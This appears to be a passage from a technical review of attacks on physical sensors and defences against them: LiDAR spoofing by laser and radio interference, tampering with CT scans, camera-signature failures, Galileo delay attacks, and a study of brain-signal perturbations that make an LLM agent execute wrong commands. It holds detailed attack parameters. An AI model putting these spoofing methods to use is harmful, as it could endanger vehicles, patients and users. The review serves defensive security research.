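The attack could arrange false points in a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. On the VLP-32c, one false pulse reaches both receivers, so the false points always appear in pairs at the same distance.

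Timing randomisation varies the interval between a sensor's pulses. Manufacturers introduced it to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. It also stops an attacker from predicting when the next pulse will fire, and any error in the attacker's guess puts the fake points at the wrong distance. On the Horizon, the attacker could add 19,182 points, three times as many as on the VLP-16, but their positions had a standard deviation of 26 metres. Pulse fingerprinting makes the sensor's own pulses recognisable. The XT32 sends pulses in pairs, and Sato and colleagues believe that it uses the spacing within each pair to recognise its own echoes. Pulses fired at random matched this spacing 113 times.

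The standard threat model thus set too low a limit on the number of points, 200 when thousands were possible. It also gave the attacker control over the pattern, which was possible on only one of the seven sensors.

A low count does not always mean that a sensor is secure. The OS1-32 has the best result in the table, at 28 points, but that count reflects the equipment available to the researchers. The sensor uses 865-nanometre light, and they had no suitable laser for that wavelength. An attacker with the right laser might do much better, although the randomised timing would still make it harder to produce a controlled pattern.

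### How far randomised timing protects

To find out whether misplaced points can still pass for a car, Sato and colleagues simulated the attack with each sensor's timing error. The table gives the share of fake cars that PointPillars, a common object detector, reported after training on different collections of road data:

| Timing error of | Standard deviation | KITTI | Waymo | nuScenes | Apollo |
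|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helios | 1.5 m | 2% | 26% | 100% | 48% |
| RealSense L515 | 7.5 m | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Horizon | 26 m | 39% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| OS1-32 | 33 m | 47% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Pixell | 110 m | 60% | 36% | 100% | 1% |

Randomisation greatly helps most of these detectors but does not help the one trained on nuScenes. That detector can recognise a car from as few as ten points, so an attacker can make it detect a fake car by placing a handful of points in roughly the right place. The same sensitivity makes it harder to hide a real car from it. The detectors trained on Waymo and Apollo data are harder to fool with a fake car but easier to hide a real one from.

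Sato and colleagues recommend making the randomisation as strong as possible, but their results do not support this for every detector. Against the detector trained on KITTI, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the error was 1.5 metres and 60% when it was 110 metres. This may be partly because they counted the attack as successful if any detected object overlapped the fake car's position, however slightly.

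Fingerprinting did little against fake cars. The researchers assumed that an attacker could still place a random 100 of the car's points, as the result for the XT32 suggests, and the success rate fell by only 3% on average. The attack still worked because detectors accept a car made of very few points, a weakness Sun and colleagues had already found. On a sensor with fingerprinting, a check like CARLO might be useful again, because a fake car of 100 points lets most beams through, but the combination would need to be tested.

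### Making real objects disappear

Attackers can also make a sensor lose genuine points, which a count of false points does not measure. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at the sensors more often than the sensors fired their own, so that at least one fell into every measurement. The points of a real object then jumped to random distances or vanished. The attacker does not need to predict when the sensor will fire, so randomising the timing does not prevent the attack. In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector failed to report five cars ahead for over ten seconds.

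The researchers also simulated drives at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with ten runs for each distance at which the attack began. With the characteristics of the VLP-16 or the randomised Helios, the vehicle crashed in every run if the attack began 18 metres or more from the stationary car. With those of the XT32 it never crashed, even in the 60 runs where the attack began 15 to 20 metres away, distances at which the other sensors led to crashes at least half the time. Fingerprinting therefore protects well against this attack because the sensor keeps most of the genuine points, but it hardly hinders fake cars.

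A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match but would shorten the sensor's range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so if the sensor sends N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power. Sato and colleagues estimate that the range then falls by a factor of √N, so using four pulses instead of one would cut a range of 120 metres to 60.

### Interference instead of light

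In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked LiDARs with radio waves instead of light. The sensors' internal wiring picked up the waves like an antenna. By shaping the interference to resemble echoes, they added over 16,000 points to the output of a VLP-16. They compare this with a laser attack that had added fewer than 3,000 at the same rotation speed, which makes their method look five times as powerful. But it is only about two and a half times the 6,523 points of Sato and colleagues, and even that assumes equal rotation speeds, since a slower sensor takes more measurements per turn.

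Several of their other attacks cannot be measured by counting false points. In one, interference shifted the measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, which may alter a large part of the point cloud while moving each point very little. In another, interference made the LiDAR's internal temperature readings jump between −200°C and 150°C when the actual temperature was about 40°C, and points disappeared from the output. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sensor's fault detection, which discards measurements when a component seems to be failing. They could also make a VLP-16 switch itself off by falsifying its motor speed reading, and it stayed off until someone restarted it.

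Jin and colleagues tested five LiDAR models with interference from an antenna 30 centimetres away. Points disappeared on all five, though only partially on three of them, and two of the five switched off. Four of the five had randomised timing, and three of these also encoded their pulses, but neither feature stops interference that enters behind the photodetector. The signal generator and amplifier cost about $52,000 together, but Jin and colleagues expect that cheaper devices would be enough once an attacker knows a sensor's weak point.

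Most of these results come from stationary sensors. On a road, a laser attacker has to keep the beam on a small moving target. Sato and colleagues left such tests to later work, although they consider them feasible. Radio waves need less precise aim. Jin and colleagues used them to hide an object from a LiDAR five metres away, and also ran feasibility tests with a moving LiDAR. A carmaker cannot infer from the distances tested what could happen on a motorway.

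### Cameras, microphones and motion sensors

Other sensors also respond to signals they weren't designed to measure. In *SoK*, a systematic review of such weaknesses, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these responses out-of-band and distinguish two kinds. Out-of-range responses are to the right kind of signal at an unintended strength or frequency, while cross-field responses are to a different kind of signal, as when the LiDAR responds to radio waves.

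Manufacturers design microphones for sounds between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, but microphones also pick up ultrasound, and their electronics distort it slightly. If the output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input, two inaudible tones of 30 and 31 kilohertz produce a third at the difference, 1 kilohertz, which the device records as ordinary sound. Researchers have used this effect to give voice commands that people nearby could not hear. They have also sent commands with laser light, which warms parts of the microphone so that they move as if sound had reached them.

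Accelerometers and gyroscopes contain tiny moving parts with a natural vibration frequency. Sound at that frequency shakes them, and the sensor's output then shows motion that did not occur. Very strong light pushes the output of optical sensors, including those in cameras, to its maximum, where it no longer varies with the scene.

Real filters weaken signals at unwanted frequencies without removing them entirely. If a filter reduces a signal to a thousandth of its strength, an attacker can get the same effect as before by making the signal a thousand times stronger. A filter therefore raises the power an attacker needs, but it does not enforce a budget, because it sets no upper limit on what reaches the model.

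Digitisation can make the problem worse. A sensor that takes 1,000 samples per second records a 1,010 hertz vibration as a 10 hertz one, because the two produce identical samples. Software therefore cannot distinguish the false signal from a real one. A filter has to act before digitisation, where it has the weakness just described.

Xiao and colleagues arrange the possible conversions between seven kinds of physical signal, such as light into heat or movement into voltage, in a table with 49 cells. An engineer can search the table for paths that end in a false reading. This is more systematic than waiting for the next published attack, but it shows only that a path exists. Engineers still need bench tests to find out how strong the signal must be and from what distance it works. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge doubts in the literature about whether some laboratory attacks are practical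 outside the lab.

Out-of-band responses also weaken the case for mixing different kinds of sensor to limit how many an attacker can corrupt. A single radio transmitter might disturb both a LiDAR and a microphone because both contain wiring, even though a laser that fools the LiDAR will not fool the microphone in the same way.

### What a measured budget is worth

The five LiDAR figures come from different attack equipment but the same model of sensor:

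| Measurement on the VLP-16 | False points | Main change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (2017) | 10 | predicted the sensor's pulses |
| Cao and colleagues (2019) | 60 | faster laser, lens |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | 200 | better lens and timing circuit |
| Sato and colleagues (2023) | over 6,000 | well-aligned beam, more precise timing |
| Jin and colleagues (2024) | over 16,000 | radio interference instead of light |

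In the laser attacks alone, the number of false points rose about 600-fold in six years because the attackers' equipment improved. A bench measurement shows the minimum that attackers can do, but the designer of a defence needs to know the maximum. If someone had proved in 2020 that a detector withstands any 200 false points, the proof would still be correct, but it would not cover attackers who can build the equipment of 2023.

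The figure also applies to only one model of sensor. Sato and colleagues used similar equipment on seven models and got between 28 and 19,182 points, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a result from a competitor's sensor. They could not test 1,550-nanometre LiDARs or the sensors Waymo builds for its robotaxis.

A count of injected points describes what an attacker can do only if the attack sends false pulses. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reviews 19 physical attacks on LiDAR perception, some of which use reflective surfaces or specially shaped objects instead.

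A measured budget is still better than an ε chosen because people cannot see the change. It applies to a particular sensor and comes with a date and a description of the equipment, so others can repeat the measurement and notice when the budget has become obsolete. A manufacturer can also calculate the safety margin. A defence that fails at 1,500 points had a safety factor of 7.5 against the equipment of 2020 and none against that of 2023. Certification schemes go further and rate the equipment, time and expertise an attack requires, which they call its attack potential.

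A sensor's design sets some limits that an attacker cannot overcome with better equipment. A VLP-16 lidar at 600 revolutions per minute can report at most about 28,900 points per turn, and each must lie along a beam and within range. A budget based only on these limits is as loose as one that lets an attacker replace a whole camera image. Unpredictable pulses are a more useful restriction, because the attacker must wait for each pulse before responding, and the response cannot travel faster than light. Challenge-response checks, in which a sensor deliberately varies its signal and examines what comes back, use the same principle.

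## Tests of methods that protect data between the sensor and the model

After a sensor digitises a measurement, cryptography can protect the resulting bits far more strictly than a filter can protect an analogue signal. If the sensor signs its data and the computer that runs the model checks the signature, the perturbation budget for later tampering is zero. The computer rejects any frame that an attacker on the cable has altered, whether the attacker changed one pixel by one level or replaced the whole frame.

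### How a signature enforces a budget of zero

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The camera keeps a private key and uses it to compute a short code s from each frame x. The computer receives a frame x′ with s and uses the matching public key to run a check that succeeds if x′ = x. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a code that makes the check succeed for a different frame.

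The computer can therefore check whether the perturbation is zero without a separate copy of x, which a monitor that examines only the picture cannot do. But the check gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot enforce a budget of 8/255, and it also rejects frames after harmless changes such as compression. The computer has to check each frame before cropping or rescaling it, and the signature does not protect against software that alters the frame after the check.

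The scheme also assumes that the private key never leaves the camera, since anyone who copies it can sign any picture. The Phoblographer, a photography site, contrasts Leica, which adds a dedicated chip to the camera's circuit board, with Nikon, whose customers load a digital certificate through a cloud service. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine camera, so it doesn't need to be secret. Security depends more on whether someone who opens the camera can read out the private key. A dedicated chip can make the key hard to read out, but it still signs whatever the rest of the camera sends it.

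A valid signature also does not show that a frame is recent. An attacker could record signed frames of an empty road and play them back when the road is no longer empty. To prevent this, the camera can include a counter in the signed data, or a random number that the computer has just sent. The computer also needs a deadline for each frame to arrive, because an attacker can delay frames. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during a one-second delay.

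A clock in the camera is a weaker solution. Canon sells a signing system to news organisations and warns that the signed capture time comes from the camera's internal clock, which may be wrong. The system also adds timestamps from outside authorities, but these only prove that a photograph existed by a certain time. That may be enough for a newspaper, but a car must check that a frame is at most a fraction of a second old.

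Finally, the computer has to hold the right public key, have a list of the keys the manufacturer has withdrawn, and reject unsigned frames. If it accepts unsigned frames to support older cameras, an attacker can bypass the check by removing the signature.

### The link between a car's camera and its computer

A car camera that captures 30 frames per second, with 8 million pixels per frame and 12 bits per pixel, produces about 2.9 gigabits per second. Public-key signatures on every frame would be slow, so designers can use a message authentication code instead. The camera and the computer agree on a shared secret key when the car starts. The camera uses it to compute a short code from each frame and a counter, and the computer repeats the calculation and compares the codes. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that standardises camera interfaces, has published security specifications for such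 links.

How much of the sensing chain the code protects depends on which chips compute and check it. Usually, one chip between the image sensor and the processor prepares the data for the cable and another unpacks it. If these two chips compute and check the code, it protects the cable but not the connections on either side. If the image sensor computes the code and the processor that runs the network checks it, the code protects the frame all the way between them. Protecting only part of each frame can save power, but it lets an attacker change the rest without limit.

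For the sign-recognition network, a fully authenticated link removes the need for a certificate against tampering on the cable. It does not protect against a sticker on the sign or a laser aimed at the lens, because the camera signs the resulting frame like any other. An attacker can still cut the cable, so the car must be able to stop safely without the camera.

### A hospital without signatures

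With a hospital's permission, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, hid a small computer on the network between a CT scanner's workstation and the server that stores the scans. Installing it took 30 seconds. When they scanned a medical dummy, they could read the scan in transit. The workstation sent it twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but carried the scan in readable form.

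They tested the effect of tampering separately, on public scans from a lung-cancer study. Neural networks added signs of cancer to some scans and removed them from others. Three radiologists, who did not know about the tampering, and a prize-winning screening program then diagnosed the patients:

| Reader | Cancer added: diagnosed with cancer | Cancer removed: declared free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
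| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening program | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled the program completely, but by their figures the program still found cancer in four of the patients. In a second trial with 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack. Added cancers still deceived them in 60% or 70% of cases, and removals in 87% or 90%, because the paper gives different figures in different passages.

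Each alteration changes a few tens of thousands of points in a scan that can have more than 157 million. A budget on the share of altered points would have to be tiny to rule out such a change, whereas a signature check fails if a single point differs.

Mirsky and colleagues consider having the scanner digitally sign its scans the best way to detect the attack. The standard file format for medical scans already had a place for signatures and some suppliers offered the feature, but the researchers had not seen a hospital use it. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Hospitals may have improved since 2019, so the test is evidence of what an attacker can do over an unsigned link, not of how well hospitals protect scans today.

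A signature from the scanner's workstation would have exposed any change made by the hidden computer. Malicious software could still have altered the scan on the workstation before signing, or in the radiologist's viewing program after the signature was checked. Mirsky and colleagues name both the workstation and the viewing program as possible targets.

### The Nikon camera that signed a generated image

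Signed photographs provide more evidence of how such schemes fail. C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how to attach signed records of a picture's origin and editing. Nikon (2025) announced a C2PA service for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and suspended it nine days later.

The likely reason, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), was the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which could merge signed and unsigned pictures into one signed file. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had used this mode to get a signature for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got a signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed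 picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen.

The scheme failed because the camera signed pixel values that its own sensor had not recorded, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography or steal a key. A car camera could have the same weakness if, for example, a test mode lets engineers load stored images and the camera signs them like live ones.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, so its customers' genuine photographs also lost their proof of origin. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing photographs as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Software for checking C2PA signatures could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but did not do so by default. Horshack's forged pictures failed the check when he forced this lookup, but heise online's *Photo news* notes that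 other checking sites continued to accept them.

A carmaker would find this problem harder. A car may be offline when it needs to look up a certificate, and revoking the certificates of a flawed camera model could leave thousands of cars without a trusted camera. The carmaker would have to decide in advance whether to let those cars keep driving.

A valid signature does not prove that the scene is genuine. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* explains that C2PA mainly confirms that a picture matches its record and comes from a particular source, not that it shows reality accurately. Sony's Camera Verify service also checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. This check should detect a photograph of a screen, but not a metal road sign that someone has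 put up illegally.

### Galileo: authentic messages that arrive late

Satellite navigation has the same limitation. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, has offered message authentication as an operational service since July 2025. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the corrections for its clock. A receiver calculates its position from this information and the time the signals take to arrive. Galileo authenticates the content of the messages but not their arrival times.

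The satellites have little room for extra data, so they use short codes and publish the keys later:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data.
2. In the next 30-second block, it sends a code computed from the data with a key that is still secret.
3. In the block after that, it publishes the key, and the receiver checks the code.

The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which applying a one-way function to each key gives the one published before it. A receiver can therefore trace a new key back to a digitally signed root key, but nobody can calculate the next key from those already published.

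Once a satellite has published a key, anyone can use it to compute valid codes for false data. The receiver must therefore verify that each code arrived before its key became public, which requires a clock accurate to within about 30 seconds. The receiver must get the time from a source other than the signals it is checking. Receivers with less accurate clocks can use a second type of code, whose keys follow about five minutes later.

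Authentication codes in satellite navigation messages prevent an attacker from inventing satellite orbits, but not from rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, because the content is unchanged and the codes remain valid. Delaying one satellite's signal by 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance, and the clock check tolerates delays of up to 30 seconds. If the attacker delays all signals equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna and a wrong time. The attacker has to delay the satellites' signals by different amounts to produce other positions.

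Galileo enforces a budget of zero on changes to its messages, but no useful budget on changes to their arrival times, which determine the position just as much.

### Rules that every valid input obeys

Signatures do not help when the attacker is a legitimate source of data. Anyone may send packets to a public web server, so an attacker's packets can be authentic. The operator can still reject inputs that break the rules of their domain, such as a network connection that uses the UDP protocol but carries the control flags of TCP, a different protocol.

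In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) used a program to learn such rules from data. The program starts with a large set of possible rules and deletes every rule that any observed example breaks. In a simplified version of their example, the data contain the service SSH only with TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with both. Two rules remain: a connection must use TCP unless its service is DNS or NTP, and it must use UDP unless its service is SSH or DNS. Together they exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

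The researchers learned 5,330 rules from NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections based on data from 1999, and 1,995 from a collection of genuine and fraudulent websites. They then attacked classifiers for both datasets with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes many features at once. Up to 82% of the resulting adversarial examples broke at least one rule.

An attacker could try to repair these examples, so the researchers let a second program change up to 20% of the features to satisfy the rules. About 40% of the website examples could not be repaired, and the classifier labeled many of the repaired ones correctly. In the best case for the defender, accuracy rose by 34%. For this figure, the researchers counted examples that still broke a rule after the repair as correctly classified, which is reasonable if the deployed system rejects such inputs.

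The rules were much less effective against an attack that Sheatsley and colleagues designed to account for them. The attack changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the repair program could fix almost all of them. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had earlier presented other attacks that obey the rules of network data, including one that computes a single change to apply to many inputs.

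Ordinary data sometimes breaks learned rules too. Rules learned only from the training data rejected 1.7% of the unattacked network connections in the test set and 0.45% of the websites. At a rate of 1.7%, a company that handles a million connections a day would wrongly reject 17,000 of them. Stricter rules would exclude more attacks but also more legitimate inputs, and the strictest possible set would accept only the training examples.

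A rule applies to the received input alone, so it needs no reference input, but it also does not limit the distance from one. When the researchers made their attack obey the rules at every step, it could not leave a small region around some inputs. This resembles a budget, but an attacker who can submit a completely different valid record does not have to reach it in small steps.

This approach does little to protect camera data. The time needed to learn the rules grows exponentially with the number of features, and Sheatsley and colleagues used only 10 or 11. They also note that images lack most of the constraints found in network data, since almost any combination of pixel values is a possible image.

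### Federated learning, where a norm can be checked

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device, or client, calculates how the model's parameters should change and sends this update to a server, which adds up the updates. A malicious client could send an update large enough to outweigh all the others. If the system hides individual updates to protect privacy, the server cannot find such an update by inspecting them.

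*RoFL* (2021) describes a protocol that limits the hidden updates. The server sets a bound B, and each client has to prove that the norm of its update is below B without revealing the update. For each parameter change w, the client sends a commitment, which in its basic form is

C = gʷ · hʳ,

where g and h are public and r is a random number that conceals w. The client cannot later claim that C contained a different w. Multiplying the commitments of two clients gives a commitment to the sum of their changes, so the server can add up updates that it cannot read.

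To enforce an ℓ∞ bound, the client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that each parameter change lies in the permitted range, which convinces the server without revealing anything else about the change. For an ℓ2 bound, the client also commits to the squares of the parameter changes and proves bounds on those squares. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the size of the proofs grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, while the time to produce and check them grows linearly.

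The server can enforce this norm exactly, because the norm depends only on the submitted update. It is the update's distance from zero, which represents no change to the model. A camera frame's perturbation can't be checked this way, because it is the distance from an unperturbed frame that nobody has. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) uses as its reference a model that the server trains on clean data, and clients prove that their models are close to it. This also works because the server has the reference, but it requires data that the server can trust.

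An update with a small norm can still be harmful, and the bound applies to each client separately. Suppose the server averages 1,000 updates, each with an ℓ2 norm of at most B. Replacing an honest update with a malicious one changes it by at most 2B, so an attacker who controls ten clients can shift the average by at most 0.02B. An attacker who controls 500 can shift it by at most B. The server therefore also needs a way to stop one attacker from registering as hundreds of clients.

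### A guarantee that depends on an isolated input

Some guarantees require that one input path stays out of the attacker's reach, and set no limit on the size of a perturbation. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) studies systems in which a neural network decodes brain signals into commands and a large language model agent carries them out. The experiments used recordings from 60 people who moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. The only possible actions were harmless cursor movements.

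One defence is to have two different networks decode the same recording and let the agent act only if they agree. Tai optimised a single perturbation against both networks, and the agent carried out the wrong command every time. The second network did not help because the attacker controlled the input to both.

Another defence checks each command against a second recording, which a separately trained network decodes. The system accepts the command only if this network's score exceeds a threshold. Tai set the threshold using recordings in which the person had not given that command, so that at most about 5% of them should pass. This limit holds however strongly the attacker perturbs the first recording, provided that the attacker cannot alter the second recording and that the second recording's scores behave like those used to set the threshold.

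Tai tested what happens when the attacker can alter the second recording as well, by at most 8% of the signal's standard deviation at any point:

| Source of the second recording | Attacker alters it | Unauthorised commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| same person, same session | no | 5.3% |
| same person, different run on the same day | no | 4.0% |
| different person | no | 4.8% |
| same person, same session | yes | 99.8% |
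| different person | yes | 99.9% |

With 800 cases per row, the 5.3% rate is compatible with the intended limit. Making the perturbation of the first recording four times larger did not change this rate. Tai rightly calls that result a consequence of the assumption rather than a test of it, because the confirming network never receives the first recording. The protection also burdens users, since at this setting the system confirmed only about a third of genuine commands.

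All the attacks altered stored recordings, so the experiment does not show whether anyone could alter the signals in a real headset. It does show that how well the second recording is isolated matters far more than how much the first is perturbed. A manufacturer could sign the second recording to protect it after digitisation, but the electrodes and their wires would remain exposed. If both recordings come from the same headset, one source of interference might reach both.

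## Tests of methods that check the physical signal

A sensor cannot sign a reading before digitising it. A microphone, for example, turns sound into a voltage but has no computing power to authenticate it, so the electronics behind it have to accept whatever arrives. Designers can still test the signal itself by switching part of the sensor on and off unpredictably and checking whether the signal changes accordingly, or by looking for disagreements between signals that an attack affects differently.

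### PyCRA: measuring while the sensor is silent

An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what comes back, as a LiDAR does with light. PyCRA, a method that Shoukry and other researchers published in 2015, tests such a sensor by interrupting its transmission:

1. The sensor turns its transmitter off at a random moment, while its receiver keeps measuring.
2. If nobody else is transmitting, the received signal drops to the background level. The transmitter comes back on and measurement continues.
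3. If the signal does not drop, someone else must be sending it, and the system raises an alarm.

While the sensor is silent, the correct reading is only background noise, so PyCRA has a known reference input and needs no assumption about how strong the attacker's signal is. It does need the attacker to keep transmitting briefly after the sensor stops, but anyone who can see the sensor's light can also see it turn off.

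*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can stop a false signal before PyCRA detects it. A digital system measures at intervals, which are 5 microseconds long at the 200,000 samples per second used in the original PyCRA work. According to a course summary of *Sampling Race*, the attacker's circuit reacted in 2.8 microseconds, so the false signal could be gone before the next sample. The attack was demonstrated on an infrared sensor that counts the drops in a medical infusion pump, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

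A sensor that sampled every microsecond would have caught this attacker, but a faster circuit could have beaten that sensor too. The attacker's 2.8-microsecond delay came from its electronics, not a physical limit, since light travels about 840 metres in that time. For an attacker one metre away, the minimum delay is the 6.7 nanoseconds light takes to travel there and back. To notice a false signal that lasts only that long, the sensor would need to take about 150 million samples per second, 750 times the earlier rate of 200,000.

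Faster sampling would not be enough for a long-range sensor, because its own echoes keep arriving after it stops transmitting. A LiDAR with a range of 100 metres can receive genuine echoes for another 667 nanoseconds, so the silence test could not detect an attacker who stops within that time.

A system using PyCRA also loses some readings, because the sensor measures nothing during a silence. Long or frequent silences can make a machine hard to control. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust and general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. The course summary mentions two alternatives: combining different types of sensor and shielding the whole measurement from outside signals. Shielding might work for a drop counter, whose drops fall inside a small chamber, but a LiDAR has to be open to the road.

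### Switching a sensor in a secret pattern

Radio interference can change a reading on the wire between the sensing element and the digitiser, as it did in the bench tests on LiDARs. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2022), recounts attacks in which researchers disturbed heart implants, falsified temperature readings in baby incubators and sent voice commands into a smartphone through its earphone cable. Zhang also injected messages into a digital vehicle cable. An authentication code could reveal that change, but an analogue wire needs a different check.

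*Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems* (Zhang and Rasmussen, 2020) describes a method that checks a sensor's output while the sensor has no power. The output should then be quiet, so any disturbance on the wire must come from somewhere else. The method also works for sensors that do not transmit anything, such as microphones and thermometers.

The microcontroller switches the sensor's power according to a secret sequence of bits. For a 1, the sensor is first off and then on, and for a 0 it is first on and then off. The microcontroller takes one sample in each half. Suppose that the secret sequence is 1100, the correct reading is 2 volts and the output of a switched-off sensor is 0 volts:

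| Secret bit | No attack | Attacker adds 0.5 V throughout | Attacker guesses the third bit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| 1 | 0, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| 0 | 2.0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5 |
| 0 | 2.0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0 |

The microcontroller raises an alarm if a sample from a switched-off period is not zero, or if the samples from the switched-on periods differ from one another. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to change every switched-on sample by the same amount and leave the switched-off samples unchanged. This requires guessing all n bits correctly, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The chance is one in 16 with four bits and less than one in a million with 20.

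These figures apply only if the measured quantity stays constant throughout the sequence. Zhang's temperature experiment used 284 samples per second, so a 20-bit sequence would take about 0.14 seconds, and room temperature stays constant for that long. Sound changes too quickly, so unequal samples no longer indicate an attack. An attacker who changes only k samples then escapes detection with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is one half for one sample and less than one in a thousand for ten. A single false sample causes an audible click, which a filter can remove if no real sound changes that fast.

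Zhang tested the method on a microphone. A phone played a tone and an antenna injected a tone of the same pitch, both from 10 centimetres away. Without the defence, the recordings of the two tones had a correlation above 0.93, where 1 means identical waveforms. With the defence, the system detected the attack in all 100 measurements under each of two attack conditions and raised no false alarms in 100 measurements without an attack.

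The experiment did not test the secrecy of the pattern. The microphone repeated the sequence 1100, and the attacker transmitted continuously without trying to avoid the silent periods, so almost any switching would have exposed the attack. The figure of 1/2ⁿ comes from the proof alone. The experiment also had too few measurements to establish a low false-alarm rate, since no false alarms in 100 measurements is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. If every pass through the four-bit pattern counts as a measurement, the microphone makes 10,000 per second, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

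Real circuits produce some voltage even in the silent periods, so the system has to tolerate it. Zhang's microphone circuit produced about 1.15 volts when the microphone was off, and the system accepted anything from 1.13 to 1.17 volts. An attacker who shifts the voltage by a hundredth of a volt or so may therefore go unnoticed without guessing anything. In effect, the method enforces a small budget, measured in volts at the digitiser, for interference that continues through the silent periods. The designer still has to work out how far such a shift can move the final reading.

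The proof assumes that the attacker has no information about the secret sequence, rather than limiting the strength of the interference. A microphone does not emit light that reveals the switching, but Xiao and colleagues note that circuit wires can radiate traces of the signals they carry. An attacker who could pick up such traces would have to stop transmitting before the next sample that the system checks, as with PyCRA. Zhang's system ignores the first sample after each switch because the voltage takes 2.45 microseconds to settle. This would give the attacker between 1.5 and 3 microseconds to stop, and the circuit that defeated PyCRA needed 2.8. Further measurements are needed to determine whether anyone could read the pattern from outside a real device.

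The method also does not cover false signals that enter through the sensing element. If an attacker aims ultrasound or a laser at the microphone, the false sound should disappear when the microphone is off, just as a real sound does. Designers have to leave the amplifier on during the check, because an amplifier without power would hide the interference.

The method requires a faster digitiser and a power supply that the microcontroller can switch. Recording sound up to 20 kilohertz normally takes at least 40,000 samples per second. Switching doubles this to 80,000 in theory, but Zhang used 666,800 so that enough samples remained after discarding those near each switch.

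### Comparing a LiDAR with motion sensors

A robot can work out how far it has moved by matching each LiDAR point cloud with the previous one. This is part of SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a machine maps its surroundings and finds its own position on the map. False points can make the matching program calculate a movement that did not happen. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in places with few distinctive structures, because elsewhere buildings and furniture usually provide enough genuine points to correct the error.

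D-SLAMSpoof, their new attack, works among buildings too. The researchers assume an attacker who has a single laser device at the roadside and knows the vehicle's route and the type of LiDAR but cannot access its software. They arrange the false points so that the errors all push the estimated position the same way, and move the points between scans so that the errors add up.

Matching programs ignore pairs of points that are further apart than a set distance, which gives the attacker a budget for false movement in each scan. D-SLAMSpoof stays within that distance and lets the error build up over many scans, much as a silent attacker keeps residuals below an alarm threshold. In a real-world test among many structures, it disrupted FAST-LIO2, a widely used program on which two older attacks had no effect.

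FAST-LIO2 already combines the LiDAR with an inertial measurement unit, a set of motion sensors that measures acceleration and rotation. Combining the two therefore did not prevent the attack, even though the attacker had left the motion sensors alone. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence, ISD-SLAM, that keeps the two sources apart and compares them:

1. One program estimates the vehicle's movement from the LiDAR scans. Another uses dead reckoning, which adds up the movements measured by the inertial sensors or the wheels.
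2. The system calculates how much the two estimates differ in direction and in speed, and combines the differences into a weighted sum D.
3. If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR estimate and continues with dead reckoning.
4. After the attack, it restarts the LiDAR program and joins the new path to the old one.

The researchers report that ISD-SLAM detects localisation errors caused by spoofing with over 90% accuracy. An operator cannot work out from accuracy alone how often the system misses attacks or raises false alarms. If it made ten comparisons per second and 1% of those on an ordinary drive exceeded the threshold, it would abandon its LiDAR estimate every ten seconds on average.

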